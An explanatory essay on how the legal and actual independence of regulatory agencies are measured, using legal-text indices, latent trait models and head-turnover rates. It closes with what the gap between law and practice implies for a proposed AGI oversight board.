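# Legal and Actual Independence of Regulatory Agencies: How Each Is Measured and What the Gap Implies for an AGI Board

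## What it means for a regulator to be independent

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes or enforces rules for private actors and does not take direct orders from a minister or president. Such agencies oversee electricity grids, phone networks, banks, medicines and company mergers in many countries. The laws that create them usually give their heads some protection from politicians, but that protection does not always work. In December 2024 Slovenia's government, facing anger over a new way of charging for use of the electricity grid, called on the council of the country's energy regulator to resign, even though EU law allows council members to be removed mid-term only for misconduct or for failing to meet the law's conditions on independence. Two of the five members left, the council lost its quorum, and in February 2025 the governing coalition passed a bill that cut the charge.

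The government did not break the rule on dismissal, because it asked for resignations instead. It announced that it would propose dismissing the remaining three members, but held back after the European Commission's *Independence of the Slovenian regulatory authority for energy* (2025) reminded it of EU law. The government said only that it would take its time, according to European Newsroom's *The European Commission warns about the independence of regulators*. The bill then bypassed the council. *Parliament intervenes in electricity network charges*, in The Slovenia Times, reports that the bill lowered the highest household rate to the level of the second highest for January and February and left the grid operator to cover an estimated €19.5 million. Yet the Commission's letter had described network charges as a matter for the regulator alone, which neither governments nor legislatures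 may restrict. Tina Seršen, a state secretary at the environment ministry, replied to critics that even an independent regulator must work within national climate and energy goals, and that households with solar panels faced bills more than 200% higher. She may have been right about the household bills, but parliament still overrode the regulator's decision for two months.

### On paper and in practice

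Scholars of regulation distinguish two kinds of independence. De jure (or formal) independence is the protection from politicians that an agency gets from the laws that create and govern it. These laws determine how long the agency's head serves, who may dismiss the head and for what reasons, whether a minister may overturn the agency's decisions, and who controls its budget. De facto (or actual) independence is the degree to which the agency makes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard to their preferences. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2012), a study of Western European regulators, uses "interference" to mean inducements and threats.

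Independence in practice depends on whose preferences a regulator follows as much as on whether anyone interferes. A regulator who guesses what the minister wants and does it without being asked is not independent in practice, but leaves no evidence of this. This is a large part of why actual independence is hard to measure, and why researchers rely on indirect signs such as how often agency heads leave.

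Independence is also a matter of degree. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, place agencies on a continuum and require both that an agency forms its own preferences and that it can act on them without outside constraint. An agency can fall short on either condition. For example, a board of the minister's old friends may fail the first because it wants exactly what the minister wants, even if it is completely free to act. Hanretty and Koop distinguish independence from breadth of power. A small licensing office can be very independent even though its powers are far narrower than those of a ministry, which is not independent at all.

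Regulated firms, like politicians, want things from a regulator, and they can offer it money, technical knowledge and future jobs. The economist George Stigler's "capture theory" holds that industries often end up steering the agencies meant to police them. An agency can be independent of politicians or of firms without being independent of both, and there may even be a trade-off between the two. Hanretty and Koop take up Maggetti's suggestion that an agency that relies on its industry can more easily resist politicians. A high score for independence from politicians therefore doesn't show that an agency behaves well. From here on, "independence" means independence from politicians, as it does in Hanretty and Koop.

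### Why politicians give power away

Politicians fight elections to gain power, so it is a little strange that they give some of it to officials they cannot command. The most developed explanation is credible commitment, and the standard example is an electricity company deciding whether to build a plant.

Let K be the cost of building the plant, c the cost of fuel and wages for each unit of electricity, p the price that the regulator allows and Q the quantity sold. The company's profit is (p − c)Q − K, so it will build only if it expects (p − c)Q to be at least K. Once the plant is built, K has been spent. The company cannot move the plant to another country and would get little for the scrap, so it does better to keep running at any price modestly above c than to shut down. The regulator can therefore push the price down almost to c, and consumers will still get electricity while the investors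 lose most of K.

Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, call the sum at risk an "appropriable quasi-rent", which is the cost of building minus whatever the company could recover by scrapping the plant. A plant that cost $1 billion and would fetch $100 million in parts leaves $900 million exposed. In textbook economics, total benefit is greatest when price equals the cost of producing one more unit, which here is c, so even a regulator who cares equally about the company and its customers has a reason to cut the price once the plant is built. The company can foresee this and may refuse to build. Blackman and Zeckhauser conclude that consumers gain from a regulator who can bind herself to pay investors back, though consumer advocates usually see it differently.

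Investors in the United States had some reason to worry. In the 1970s and 1980s, state utility commissions refused to let utilities recover through prices what the commissions ruled was imprudent spending on nuclear plants. Blackman and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 official estimate of $2–3 billion in disallowed costs, with $5–6 billion expected once the commissions had reviewed the unfinished plants. The higher figure is about 6% of what utilities invested in nuclear plants between 1974 and 1987. That is far from confiscation, and some of the spending may really have been imprudent. But commissions could also lower the general rate of return, which is less visible, and Blackman and Zeckhauser calculate that the real return on new utility investment averaged under 2% a year over the same period. That return also reflects utilities' other troubles in those years, so it is at most suggestive evidence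 of regulatory pressure.

Moving pricing decisions from a ministry to a commission helps investors only if the commission can then hold out against angry bill-payers and the politicians who speak for them. The credible commitment argument therefore requires actual independence. Investors gain nothing from a statute that everyone ignores, so a sensible investor will also look at how the country is governed. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller 1994) makes this point central to its comparison of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It examines how political institutions affect the scope for governments to expropriate investors by administrative means.

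A second motive is to bind a successor. The political scientist Terry Moe compared authority over policy to property that passes from one government to the next with no compensation for the loser. A government that expects to lose power can give control of its policy to an independent agency, making the policy harder for the next government to change. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) adds, drawing on later work by de Figueiredo, that this appeals less to a party that expects to return to office soon, because the agency's independence would constrain that party too.

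The remaining motives are expertise and blame-shifting. Specialists who stay in post for years learn more about grid pricing or drug trials than a minister who moves on after eighteen months. A minister who delegates a decision can also shift the blame for it, which gives politicians a selfish reason to respect an agency's independence, at least until voters stop accepting the excuse. Slovenia's government, for example, first supported the new grid charges but changed its mind when the winter bills arrived.

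Gilardi tested some of these motives on 119 regulators in seventeen European countries from about 1950 to 2002. Governments were more likely to create independent agencies when they needed to reassure investors, feared that a rival would undo their policies, or faced pressure from the EU. They also copied one another, more for the symbolic value of having an independent regulator than for what the regulator did. This last finding is a reason for caution about the others, because a government that wanted the symbol got it when the law passed, and has less reason than a government courting investors to leave the regulator alone afterwards.

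### From statute to outcome

The case for independent agencies is usually a case about results, such as more investment or safer medicines. To get from a law to a result, Hanretty and Koop point out, several things must happen in sequence:

statute → actual independence → decisions → outcomes

For legal protection to improve outcomes, it has to make the agency independent in fact, that independence has to lead the agency to decide differently from a ministry, and those different decisions have to make things better. Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. Ministers may ignore the statute. They may respect it, but the agency may still decide just what the ministry would have decided, because its staff trained at the same universities and read the same reports. Or the agency may set a price that would reward investors, but investors may stay away because the currency is collapsing.

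Each link therefore needs its own test. A finding that countries with strongly protective statutes also have more power stations would not show which link was responsible, or whether any was, since rich and law-abiding countries may write careful statutes and also attract capital. Hanretty and Koop test only the first link, from the law to actual independence. Evidence for that link would not show that the other two hold. But if the statute does not produce actual independence, it cannot be credited with any good that independent agencies do.

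### Why law and practice part

A regulator can be more independent in practice than it is in law. Hanretty and Koop note that people who draft statutes in Commonwealth countries commonly give ministers sweeping powers as a precaution against unforeseen emergencies, and do not intend ministers to use them routinely. The *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2023) contain a clause of this type. On Cabinet's recommendation, and after consulting the chairperson of an authority's board, a minister may give the authority whatever written directions he or she "considers necessary in the public interest". Anyone scoring the authority's legal independence would have to mark it down for this clause, but the text does not show whether a minister has ever issued such a direction.

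Elsewhere, politicians often ignore legal limits they dislike. Tanzanian law gives ministries no power to overturn decisions by EWURA, the energy and water regulator. But at the start of 2017 President John Magufuli reversed an 8.53% rise in electricity prices that EWURA had approved, and sacked the head of the state power company (Africanews, *Tanzania president reverses utility tariff hike, fires head of power firm*, 2017). The government later suspended EWURA's director general too.

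Even with goodwill on all sides, a statute cannot cover everything. Gilardi and Maggetti liken it to an incomplete contract because nobody can write down in advance all that an agency must do, and watching it constantly would cost too much. Habit and bargaining determine the rest. Among the sixteen European regulators they discuss, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority seem freer than their statutes suggest, whereas Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecom agency have strong legal independence but less freedom in practice.

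In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a history of American government departments from the Civil War to the 1920s, Carpenter (2001) argues that some agencies earn their freedom. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country, opposed this. Pinchot publicized his bureau's work, persuaded much of the press that no one else knew as much about forestry, and built a coalition that included the Sierra Club, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and western ranchers. He got the forests, and then charged loggers and ranchers fees that the 1905 act transferring the forests did not mention. A year later Harvey Wiley, head of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, had the support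 of more than a hundred organizations when he won a national food and drug law that Congress had previously voted down.

Carpenter argues that politicians defer to an agency, even when they would prefer a different policy, if it meets two conditions. It must have a reputation for doing something they cannot easily get elsewhere, and its supporters must come from many camps, so that no single party or interest can disown it. His contrasting case is the Interior Department, which managed vast public lands, distributed billions of dollars in Civil War pensions and, from 1902, had over $100 million to spend on irrigating dry country. Despite this formal authority, Carpenter judges it to have been perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal.

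The comparison is persuasive as history, but Carpenter's "autonomy" is stronger than de facto independence as defined above. It includes officials getting their own policies made over the objections of elected leaders, which supporters of democracy might not welcome. Reputation also takes a long time to build, and Wiley campaigned for twenty years. Carpenter insists that the reputations rested on real competence, so a new agency cannot acquire one through publicity alone.

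Whether the law holds also depends on the rule of law in the country, meaning the extent to which governments obey the law and the courts. Hanretty and Koop reason that ministers who are used to accepting defeat in court will also tolerate a regulator that acts somewhat like a court. It also helps if the regulator can get to court in time. *Intentions of the Government and the Legislature of the Republic of Slovenia* (2025), the European Commission's reply to the Slovenian regulator, raised the possibility of proceedings against the country but described national courts as the first line of protection. According to *Ustavno sodišče sprejelo odločitev o omrežnini za elektriko*, on the news site Žurnal24, the Slovenian Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the new charging method in October 2026 and found that the regulator had acted within its powers. That challenge concerned the regulator's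 method, not the bill that had cut the charge twenty months earlier.

A veto player is an actor whose agreement is needed to change a policy or law, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber of parliament. Having more veto players makes it harder for any one politician to punish a regulator, because punishment often takes a new law or a cabinet decision. But veto players also make policy itself harder to change, and Gilardi treats them as a substitute for delegation, because there is less need to protect policy by giving it to an independent agency when a later government can barely alter it. Together, these arguments suggest that countries with many veto players will write weaker protection into law and interfere less in practice. Some of the gap between law and practice could therefore arise without anyone behaving badly.

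### The AGI board

An AGI board is a proposed public body with statutory protection from elected officials and authority over the most capable AI systems, or over a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The credible commitment problem applies here because a government may sincerely promise to halt a dangerous system, then change its mind when the system is nearly finished and a rival country is close behind. The board is worth having only if it can still say no at that moment. Recent dismissals in the United States make this a real concern. *Energy Policy Today and the Story of an Independent Agency* (2026) describes several, including President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 with a short note of thanks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 on whether Congress may restrict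 such removals. A new board would also lack the kind of reputation Pinchot's bureau had, so in its first years it would depend heavily on its statute and on the willingness of the government of the day to obey it.

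## Scoring independence from the text of the law

To compare the legal protection of hundreds of agencies, researchers turn each statute into a number. They write questions that a reader can answer from the text, such as how long the agency's head serves, then score each possible answer and combine the scores. The result is less objective than it looks, because the researchers choose the questions, the scores and the way of combining them.

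The method comes from the study of central banks, where economists wanted to know whether more independent banks keep inflation lower. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index for this purpose in 1992. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* summarizes the index as 16 questions: four about the governor, three about the bank's powers relative to the government, one about its objectives and eight about limits on its lending. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti averaged the answers using the weights they found most plausible.

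The eight questions about lending are of little use for assessing a food safety agency, so Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, kept the questions about the governor, added two more and reworked most of the rest to suit regulators in general.

### Gilardi's index

Gilardi's index has 21 questions in five groups. Six questions concern the agency's head, and the same six apply to its management board. Four cover relations with government and parliament, four cover finance and organization, and one covers the agency's powers. Every answer scores from 0 to 1. For example, a term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averages the scores within each group and then averages the five groups, so each group counts for a fifth of the total.

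Suppose a country passes a law creating a Grid Commission to regulate electricity prices. Except on the commission's funding, the law's provisions follow those of the typical regulator that Hanretty and Koop (2009) put together in *Comparing regulatory agencies* from the replies of 175 agencies in 88 countries.

| Group | What the law provides, with Gilardi's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); one minister appoints (0); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); reappointment without limit (0); must be independent (1) | 0.545 |
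| Board | The same rules as for the head | 0.545 |
| Government and parliament | Law declares the agency independent (1); annual report to government for information (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); only courts can overturn decisions (1) | 0.835 |
| Finance and organization | Mix of fees and state money (0.50); government controls the budget (0); agency decides its own structure (1) and staff policy (1) | 0.625 |
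| Powers | Agency regulates the sector alone (1) | 1 |

The Commission's score is (0.545 + 0.545 + 0.835 + 0.625 + 1) / 5 = 0.71.

This would be high for Western Europe. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scored 106 regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors, mostly from questionnaires in which officials reported what their statutes contained. The average was 0.41 and the highest score was 0.83. Twenty-three of the 106 scored zero because a ministry regulated the sector and there was no separate agency. Without them, the average rises to about 0.52.

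Regulators of electricity and telecoms scored about twice as high as regulators of medicines, food and the environment, though there were many exceptions. Sweden's medicines regulator, for example, scored 0.69, well above Spain's electricity regulator at 0.44. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, the median score was below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Some countries, notably Norway, France and the United Kingdom, used much the same design across sectors, while Italy and Portugal varied a lot from one sector to the next.

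None of the 21 questions in Gilardi's index covers whether politicians can give a regulator policy instructions, though Hanretty and Koop found that they typically can. Saint Lucia's law, for example, lets a minister issue written directions. A coder could lower the score for such a clause only by stretching the meaning of another question, such as the one on who may overturn the agency's decisions.

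### Five objections

Hanretty and Koop treat breadth of power as separate from independence, so their criticism of Gilardi's index, and of others like it, starts with the question about powers. Some indices mix the two much more. Edwards and Waverman's index of telecom regulators counted greater powers to intervene in disputes between phone companies as greater independence. If "independent" regulators on such an index set lower connection charges, nobody can tell whether the independence or the powers made the difference. Agencies with more power may even be less independent. Ruffing and Weinrich, in *Mapping the European administrative space*, cite a study by Christensen and Nielsen in which EU agencies with more authority tended to have less independence.

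This one question has a large effect on the Grid Commission's score, which would fall from 0.71 to 0.56 if the law made the Commission share its powers with the government. The score would fall only to 0.69 if the law let the minister dismiss the Commission's head at will. Sharing powers therefore lowers the score almost seven times as much as exposing the head to dismissal for an unwelcome decision. That weighting is hard to defend in an index of independence.

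Statutes often have no rule on dismissal, reappointment or the length of terms, and scholars have treated these gaps inconsistently. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored a law with no rule on dismissal as if it prohibited dismissal. Hanretty and Koop complain that Gilardi read the same gap as permission. This is a little unfair, because he gave it 0.33, whereas dismissal at the minister's discretion gets zero. But he did give zero to a law with no rule on whether the head may hold another government post, as if the law allowed it. Legislators may leave out such a ban because people in their country take the regulator's independence for granted, and it hasn't occurred to them that anyone in government would take the job.

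The order of the answers is also open to doubt. Gilardi ranks appointment by parliament above appointment by the cabinet, and the cabinet above a single minister. But if independence means independence from all politicians, members of parliament are not obviously safer than ministers, especially when the cabinet has a parliamentary majority. Parliamentary appointment can even be worse, because if each party gets to fill some of the seats, the parties may choose their most loyal people and make the board very partisan.

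Gilardi conceded that any way of combining the groups was "unavoidably arbitrary" and chose equal weights as the simplest. He also tried different weights on his first 33 regulators and got similar results when he looked for the causes of independence. But weighting the groups equally gives the questions unequal weights. Each question about the head makes up a thirtieth of the total, each question about finance and organization a twentieth, and the only question about powers a fifth. Nobody argued for these ratios, which follow from how many questions each group contains.

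The last objection is that equal gaps between scores may not reflect equal differences in independence. Gilardi gives 1 if the head cannot be reappointed, 0.5 if one reappointment is possible and 0 if there is no limit. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the minister. After two terms she may well want to retire or take another job, so the prospect of a third gives the minister much less influence over her. Allowing one reappointment therefore probably reduces independence more than removing the limit does.

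Gilardi had already argued that critics should judge an index against the definition it is meant to capture, in his case the formal design in the statute, rather than every possible idea of independence. That is a good answer to the complaint that statutes differ from practice. It does not address the objection from Hanretty and Koop, who accept the focus on formal design but dispute how he turned it into a number.

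### Independence as a latent trait

Hanretty and Koop's alternative lets the data set the weights. They borrow a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's mathematical ability directly, but can infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The same pattern reveals which questions are any good: if strong pupils do no better than weak ones on a question, it probably isn't testing mathematics. Hanretty and Koop treat agencies as the pupils, legal provisions as the questions and formal independence as the hidden ability. This is a latent trait model, meaning a statistical model that infers an unobserved quantity from a set of observed answers and estimates how much each answer reveals. Its central equation is

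x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where i is an agency and j is a question about its law. The symbols work as follows.

- θ (theta) is the agency's formal independence, which the researcher wants to estimate.
- α (alpha) sets the question's starting level. When α is high, even weakly protected agencies tend to have the more protective provision.
- β (beta) is the discrimination parameter, the number for how strongly the question separates agencies with more independence from those with less.
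- ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the provision, such as a country's drafting habits. Hanretty and Koop assume that it follows a normal distribution.
- x* is a hidden score for how protective the agency's law is on that question.

Researchers never observe x*, only an answer that falls into one of several ordered categories. Thresholds in the model mark where one category ends and the next begins. For the length of a term, an x* below the lowest threshold corresponds to a term of under four years, an x* just above it to four years, and so on up to more than six. The thresholds do not have to be evenly spaced, so the model does not have to treat the steps between categories as equal.

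A researcher can learn a lot about an agency from a single answer when β is high, but almost nothing when β is close to zero. For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has α and the threshold both at zero, and ε has a standard deviation of one. If β is 1.16, the probability of having the protective provision is 88% for an agency with θ = 1 and 12% for an agency with θ = −1. If β is 0.13, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. If β is negative, the supposedly protective answer is more common among agencies with less protection.

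The data came from the survey of 175 agencies, for which Hanretty and Koop had approached 502 bodies on the membership lists of international networks in Gilardi's seven sectors. Officials can be wrong about their own statutes, so Hanretty and Koop read the laws governing the twenty European competition authorities that had replied, then answered the same questions themselves. Across 616 answers, the two sets had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high enough to rely on the officials' answers, at least for European competition authorities. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, and Hanretty and Koop warn that their results may not hold in developing countries.

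Four questions failed:

- who appoints the agency's head
- who appoints the board
- what the agency must report to the legislature
- whether the agency has exclusive competence, meaning that it regulates its sector alone.

Contrary to expectation, agencies whose leaders the executive appointed tended to have more protection in the rest of their statutes, as did agencies with heavier duties to report to parliament. Exclusive competence was almost unrelated to the other provisions, as one would expect if an agency's powers and its independence are different things. Hanretty and Koop dropped all four questions on these topics and ran the model again.

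The finding that the method of appointment is unrelated to independence on paper is the most surprising, because every index of independence Hanretty and Koop knew of included a question about appointments. Perhaps governments give regulators stronger protection when they can choose who receives it. Hanretty and Koop suggest that the method may still affect independence in practice.

They also used the model to test what gaps in a statute mean. A law with no rule on term length tends to be weak in other respects, but a law with no rule on dismissal does not, and may offer more protection overall than a law with an explicit but weak dismissal rule. They recommend treating such gaps as missing data.

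### What the model would count for more

The table shows how much each question can contribute to Gilardi's index and the discrimination parameter that Hanretty and Koop reported for it when they reused the model to study Western Europe. They describe these parameters as similar to the weights in an ordinary index.

| Question | Share of Gilardi's index | Discrimination parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Other public posts | 3.3% each for head and board | 1.52 (head), 1.25 (board) |
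| Reappointment | 3.3% each | 1.06 (head), 1.35 (board) |
| Fixed term or not | 3.3% each, together with length | 1.16 (head), 1.06 (board) |
| Length of a fixed term | included above | 0.55 (head), 1.00 (board) |
| Law requires appointees to be independent | 3.3% each | 0.96 (head), 1.17 (board) |
| Law declares the agency independent | 5% | 1.09 |
| Dismissal | 3.3% each | 0.58 (head), 0.50 (board) |
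| Control of internal organization | 5% | 0.48 |
| Duties to report to the government | 5% | 0.36 |
| Control of the budget | 5% | 0.16 |
| Source of funding | 5% | 0.13 |
| Control of staff policy | 5% | 0.13 |
| Who appoints | 3.3% each | dropped |
| Duties to report to parliament | 5% | dropped |
| Exclusive competence | 20% | dropped |

For the Grid Commission, the model would give most weight to the fixed terms and the ban on other posts, where the law is strong, and to unlimited reappointment, where it is as weak as possible. The Commission's exclusive powers, which supplied 0.20 of its 0.71 on Gilardi's index, would not affect the score. Its control over its staff and the government's control over its budget would have very little effect. The drafters could raise the Hanretty and Koop score most by limiting reappointment and lengthening the terms. Hanretty and Koop found that terms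 of more than six years were among the hardest concessions to get from a reluctant politician, while moving budget control from politicians to an audit office was among the easiest.

A high β in the table means that a provision tends to appear alongside the other protective provisions. It does not measure how much the provision protects a regulator. The ban on other posts scores high because countries that write it into law usually write in the rest too, not because a second job is a greater threat than dismissal. The 0.16 for budget control means that budget rules have little connection with rules about terms and posts. A finance minister may still be able to cripple an agency by halving its budget. Ruffing and Weinrich make a related point when they explain why they kept to an ordinary index for the EU's 38 agencies. A latent trait model needs more agencies than that, and the model is for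 finding which questions best tell agencies apart, whereas they wanted to know how far each agency was from full independence. They accepted the criticism about powers and replaced an item on binding decisions with one on whether EU institutions can interfere with an agency's policy decisions.

The choice between the two methods makes little difference to a rough ranking of agencies. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the scores as "quite strongly correlated", and when Hanretty and Koop later tried both measures as predictors of actual independence, the same factors were significant both times. The choice matters more when comparing two similar agencies or using the scores to decide what to put in a law. Neither method is a good guide to drafting, though, because both were built from the contents of statutes rather than from what happened to regulators under them.

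### Which regulators get strong protection

Gilardi used the scores to examine why some regulators have more legal protection than others. His regression on the 106 regulators supports the credible commitment argument, because governments gave the most protection to regulators of utilities, where investors have most to fear from the government changing its mind. Other things equal, regulators of electricity and telecoms scored 0.32 higher than regulators of medicines, food and the environment, and regulators of financial markets and competition scored 0.22 higher than that same group.

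Gilardi also tested whether governments protect agencies in order to bind their successors, using "replacement risk", which is high when governments are short-lived and the parties in them change a lot. Independence rose with replacement risk up to a point and then fell, as his theory predicted for countries where parties expect to return to office soon. By his estimates, independence rises by about 0.25 from the most stable country to a peak at a replacement risk of about 0.39, then falls by only about 0.06 between there and the least stable country. When Hanretty and Koop analysed Gilardi's data with their own model, independence increased with replacement risk and did not fall. Both results fit the general idea that insecure governments protect their regulators, but there is little evidence for the refinement about parties that expect a quick return.

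Countries with many veto players gave their regulators less protection. The difference was about 0.20 between the two extremes of Gilardi's scale, and the pattern also held under Hanretty and Koop's measure. This fits Gilardi's view that veto players substitute for delegation.

However, about a fifth of the regulators in these regressions were ministries with a score of zero. Gilardi also ran a model that separates the decision to create an agency from the decision about how independent to make it. Replacement risk and veto players helped explain whether an agency existed. Among existing agencies, they had no significant effect on the level of protection, and the only clear difference was that utility regulators scored 0.13 higher. Gilardi distrusts this model, with some reason, because it works badly when the same factors appear in both stages. Still, politics may determine whether a country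 has an independent regulator, while the details of the statute depend on other things.

Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, applied the same explanations to central banks in Western Europe and found both political effects reversed. Central banks had more legal independence in countries with many veto players, and less where replacement risk was high. One can explain each result separately. Perhaps only countries with many veto players find it worthwhile to make central banks independent, because a government that can easily take independence back reassures nobody by granting it. But that reasoning should also apply to electricity regulators, and Gilardi admits that existing theories cannot explain this anomaly. He notes that researchers in Latin America found the same pattern for regulators there as he found for central banks, with regulators more likely to appear in countries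 with many veto players. Lessons about legal design may therefore not carry over from one kind of institution, or one region, to another.

### American agencies

In the United States, lawyers long relied on a simple test instead of an index. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had refused to resign. Two years later the Supreme Court held that a president could not remove the leaders of agencies like the FTC for political reasons. The FTC had several members, who served fixed terms and had removal protection, so the president could dismiss them only for stated causes. Lawyers counted only agencies with these features as independent.

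Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, points out that testing for removal protection gives odd results. The statutes of the Federal Communications Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission contain no such protection, although almost everyone considers both agencies independent. Six bodies inside ordinary government departments, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, do have removal protection. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the statutes of American agencies for seven signs of independence, including removal protection, fixed terms, party balance on the board and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. They found no feature that all the supposedly independent agencies shared, and concluded that agencies lie along a spectrum of independence.

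Datla and Revesz's legal conclusion conflicts with Hanretty and Koop's advice on gaps. They argue that a president may do anything to an agency that the Constitution allows and Congress has not forbidden, so a missing rule means permission. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court instead read removal protection into a statute that did not mention it, a decision Datla and Revesz think was wrong. The text alone may therefore not settle a score, since courts can disagree about whether the same words protect an official.

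Selin recorded 50 features of 321 federal agencies from the laws in force in 2013 and, like Hanretty and Koop, used a latent variable model. Her model has two dimensions. The first covers limits on politicians' choice of agency leaders and on their power to remove them. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, no more than three members may belong to the same party, and members must be respected experts with no significant financial ties to the Department of Energy or its contractors. The second covers limits on politicians' power to review the agency's decisions. It includes whether the agency must send its draft rules and budget to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and whether it can raise and spend money without a vote in Congress.

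Selin's second dimension may help to explain why questions about money carry so little weight in Hanretty and Koop's results. Their model allows for only one kind of independence, and most of the questions are about the people in charge. If protection of those people is partly separate from protection of the agency's decisions, questions about money will look like weak evidence of the single trait even if they are good evidence of something else. Selin also compared her scores with perceptions of how responsive agencies are to politicians. She concluded that limits on review matter and that the usual focus on boards, fixed terms and removal protection hides important differences. Separate scores for people and decisions are more informative than a single score when a regulator's head is protected but its every rule needs White House clearance.

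### Keeping up with the law

A score also goes out of date. Selin notes that most earlier American work relied on the law that first established each agency, even though Congress has since amended many of these laws (the Department of Energy's more than 40 times since 1977). The *Administrative Agency Insulation Data Set Code Book* (2011), for instance, describes a data set with one entry for each agency created between 1946 and 1997. Such an entry is useful for studying why politicians design agencies as they do, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how well the law protects an agency today.

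Gilardi and Maggetti regard the lack of data over time as an important weakness of Gilardi's work, since a single snapshot cannot show whether a government has strengthened or weakened an agency's protection. Ruffing and Weinrich plan to fill this gap for the EU, whose 38 agencies have operated under 70 regulations with 143 amendments. *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* (Jordana, Fernández-i-Marín and Bianculli, 2018) introduced a dataset on the institutional features of 799 agencies in 115 countries and 17 policy sectors. It is more than four times the size of Hanretty and Koop's survey, and large enough to test whether Gilardi's findings in Western Europe hold elsewhere.

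## Counting how often agency heads leave

Pressure on a regulator often leaves no record, but outsiders can see when an agency's head leaves and who is in government at the time. Much of the research on actual independence therefore starts with lists of agency heads and the dates they left.

### Two measures from central banking

Economists who study central banks were the first to count how often agency heads leave. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) counted changes of governor in about 70 countries between 1950 and 1989. They did not rely on the law alone because practice can differ from it. In Argentina, governors had a four-year legal term, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or just the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year.

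Cukierman and colleagues use the turnover rate (TOR), which is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of an agency's chief executives. A rate of 0.25 means that the average head lasts four years. They treat a high rate as a sign of dependence because a government that often replaces the head has many chances to pick someone compliant, and may be removing people who resisted. A head who expects to leave before the government does is also easier to influence, and has little reason to start anything that takes longer than an election cycle. Since that cycle lasts at least four years in most countries, they guessed that independence declines seriously once turnover passes a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25.

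They also expected a departure soon after a change of government to be stronger evidence of political influence than one at another time. Political vulnerability (VUL) measures this as the share of government changes followed within six months by a change of the agency's chief executive. Hanretty and Koop took both measures from the 1992 article and from Cukierman and Webb (1995), *Political Influence on the Central Bank*.

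Hanretty set out the reasoning behind VUL in an earlier study of public broadcasters. Suppose a new government takes office and the broadcaster's head changes soon afterwards. If she left early, the government may have forced her out, or she may have resigned to let the government influence the choice of her successor. If her term ended, the law may set terms to match changes of government, so that each government gets its own head. Even if the timing was an accident, the new head may look like the government's choice. That last case is much weaker evidence, since nobody has put pressure on anyone. But a term that happens to end a month after an election raises VUL as much as a forced resignation does.

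The link between TOR and actual independence is even looser, as Hanretty and Koop admit. Heads may leave because they have better offers, because they were already close to retirement when they took the job, or because people in their country think a few years as a regulator is enough.

### From dates to a score

Hanretty and Koop used press releases and newspaper archives to collect the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe, or fewer than four per agency, in most cases going back to the agency's founding. They counted a new government whenever there was an election, a new prime minister or a change in the governing parties. Windows of nine and twelve months instead of six gave largely similar results, although the link between legal and actual independence then fell just short of statistical significance.

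Suppose the Grid Commission, whose statute scored a high 0.71 on Gilardi's index, has had five heads in 20 years, an average of four years each. Suppose also that the government changed five times in that period, and that a new head took over within six months after two of those changes. To put TOR and VUL on the same scale, Hanretty and Koop subtract the sample mean from each and divide by the standard deviation.

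| | Grid Commission | Sample mean | Standard deviation | Standardized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOR | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| VUL | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.21 |

They then average the two standardized values and subtract the result from one, so that a higher score means more independence:

1 − (0.50 + 2.21) / 2 ≈ −0.36

The average agency scores 1, and scores in the sample range from −2.03 to 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The Commission is therefore far less independent in practice than the average agency, despite its strong statute.

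Most of the drop comes from VUL, which depends on very few events. If a new head had followed only one of the five changes of government, the Commission would have scored 0.36. A single departure, perhaps for health reasons, can therefore move an agency's score by most of a standard deviation. Even if the Commission's heads left at random, at a rate of 0.25 a year, there would be about an 11% chance that a new head followed two or more of the five changes of government within six months.

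By the same arithmetic, if heads across the whole sample left at random at the average rate of 0.19 a year, about 9% of government changes would be followed by a new head within six months. The average VUL is also 0.09, so as a rough estimate, heads left no more often after a change of government than at any other time. One reason may be that a new government is defined broadly. An election that returns the same ministers counts as a change, though it gives them little new reason to replace a regulator.

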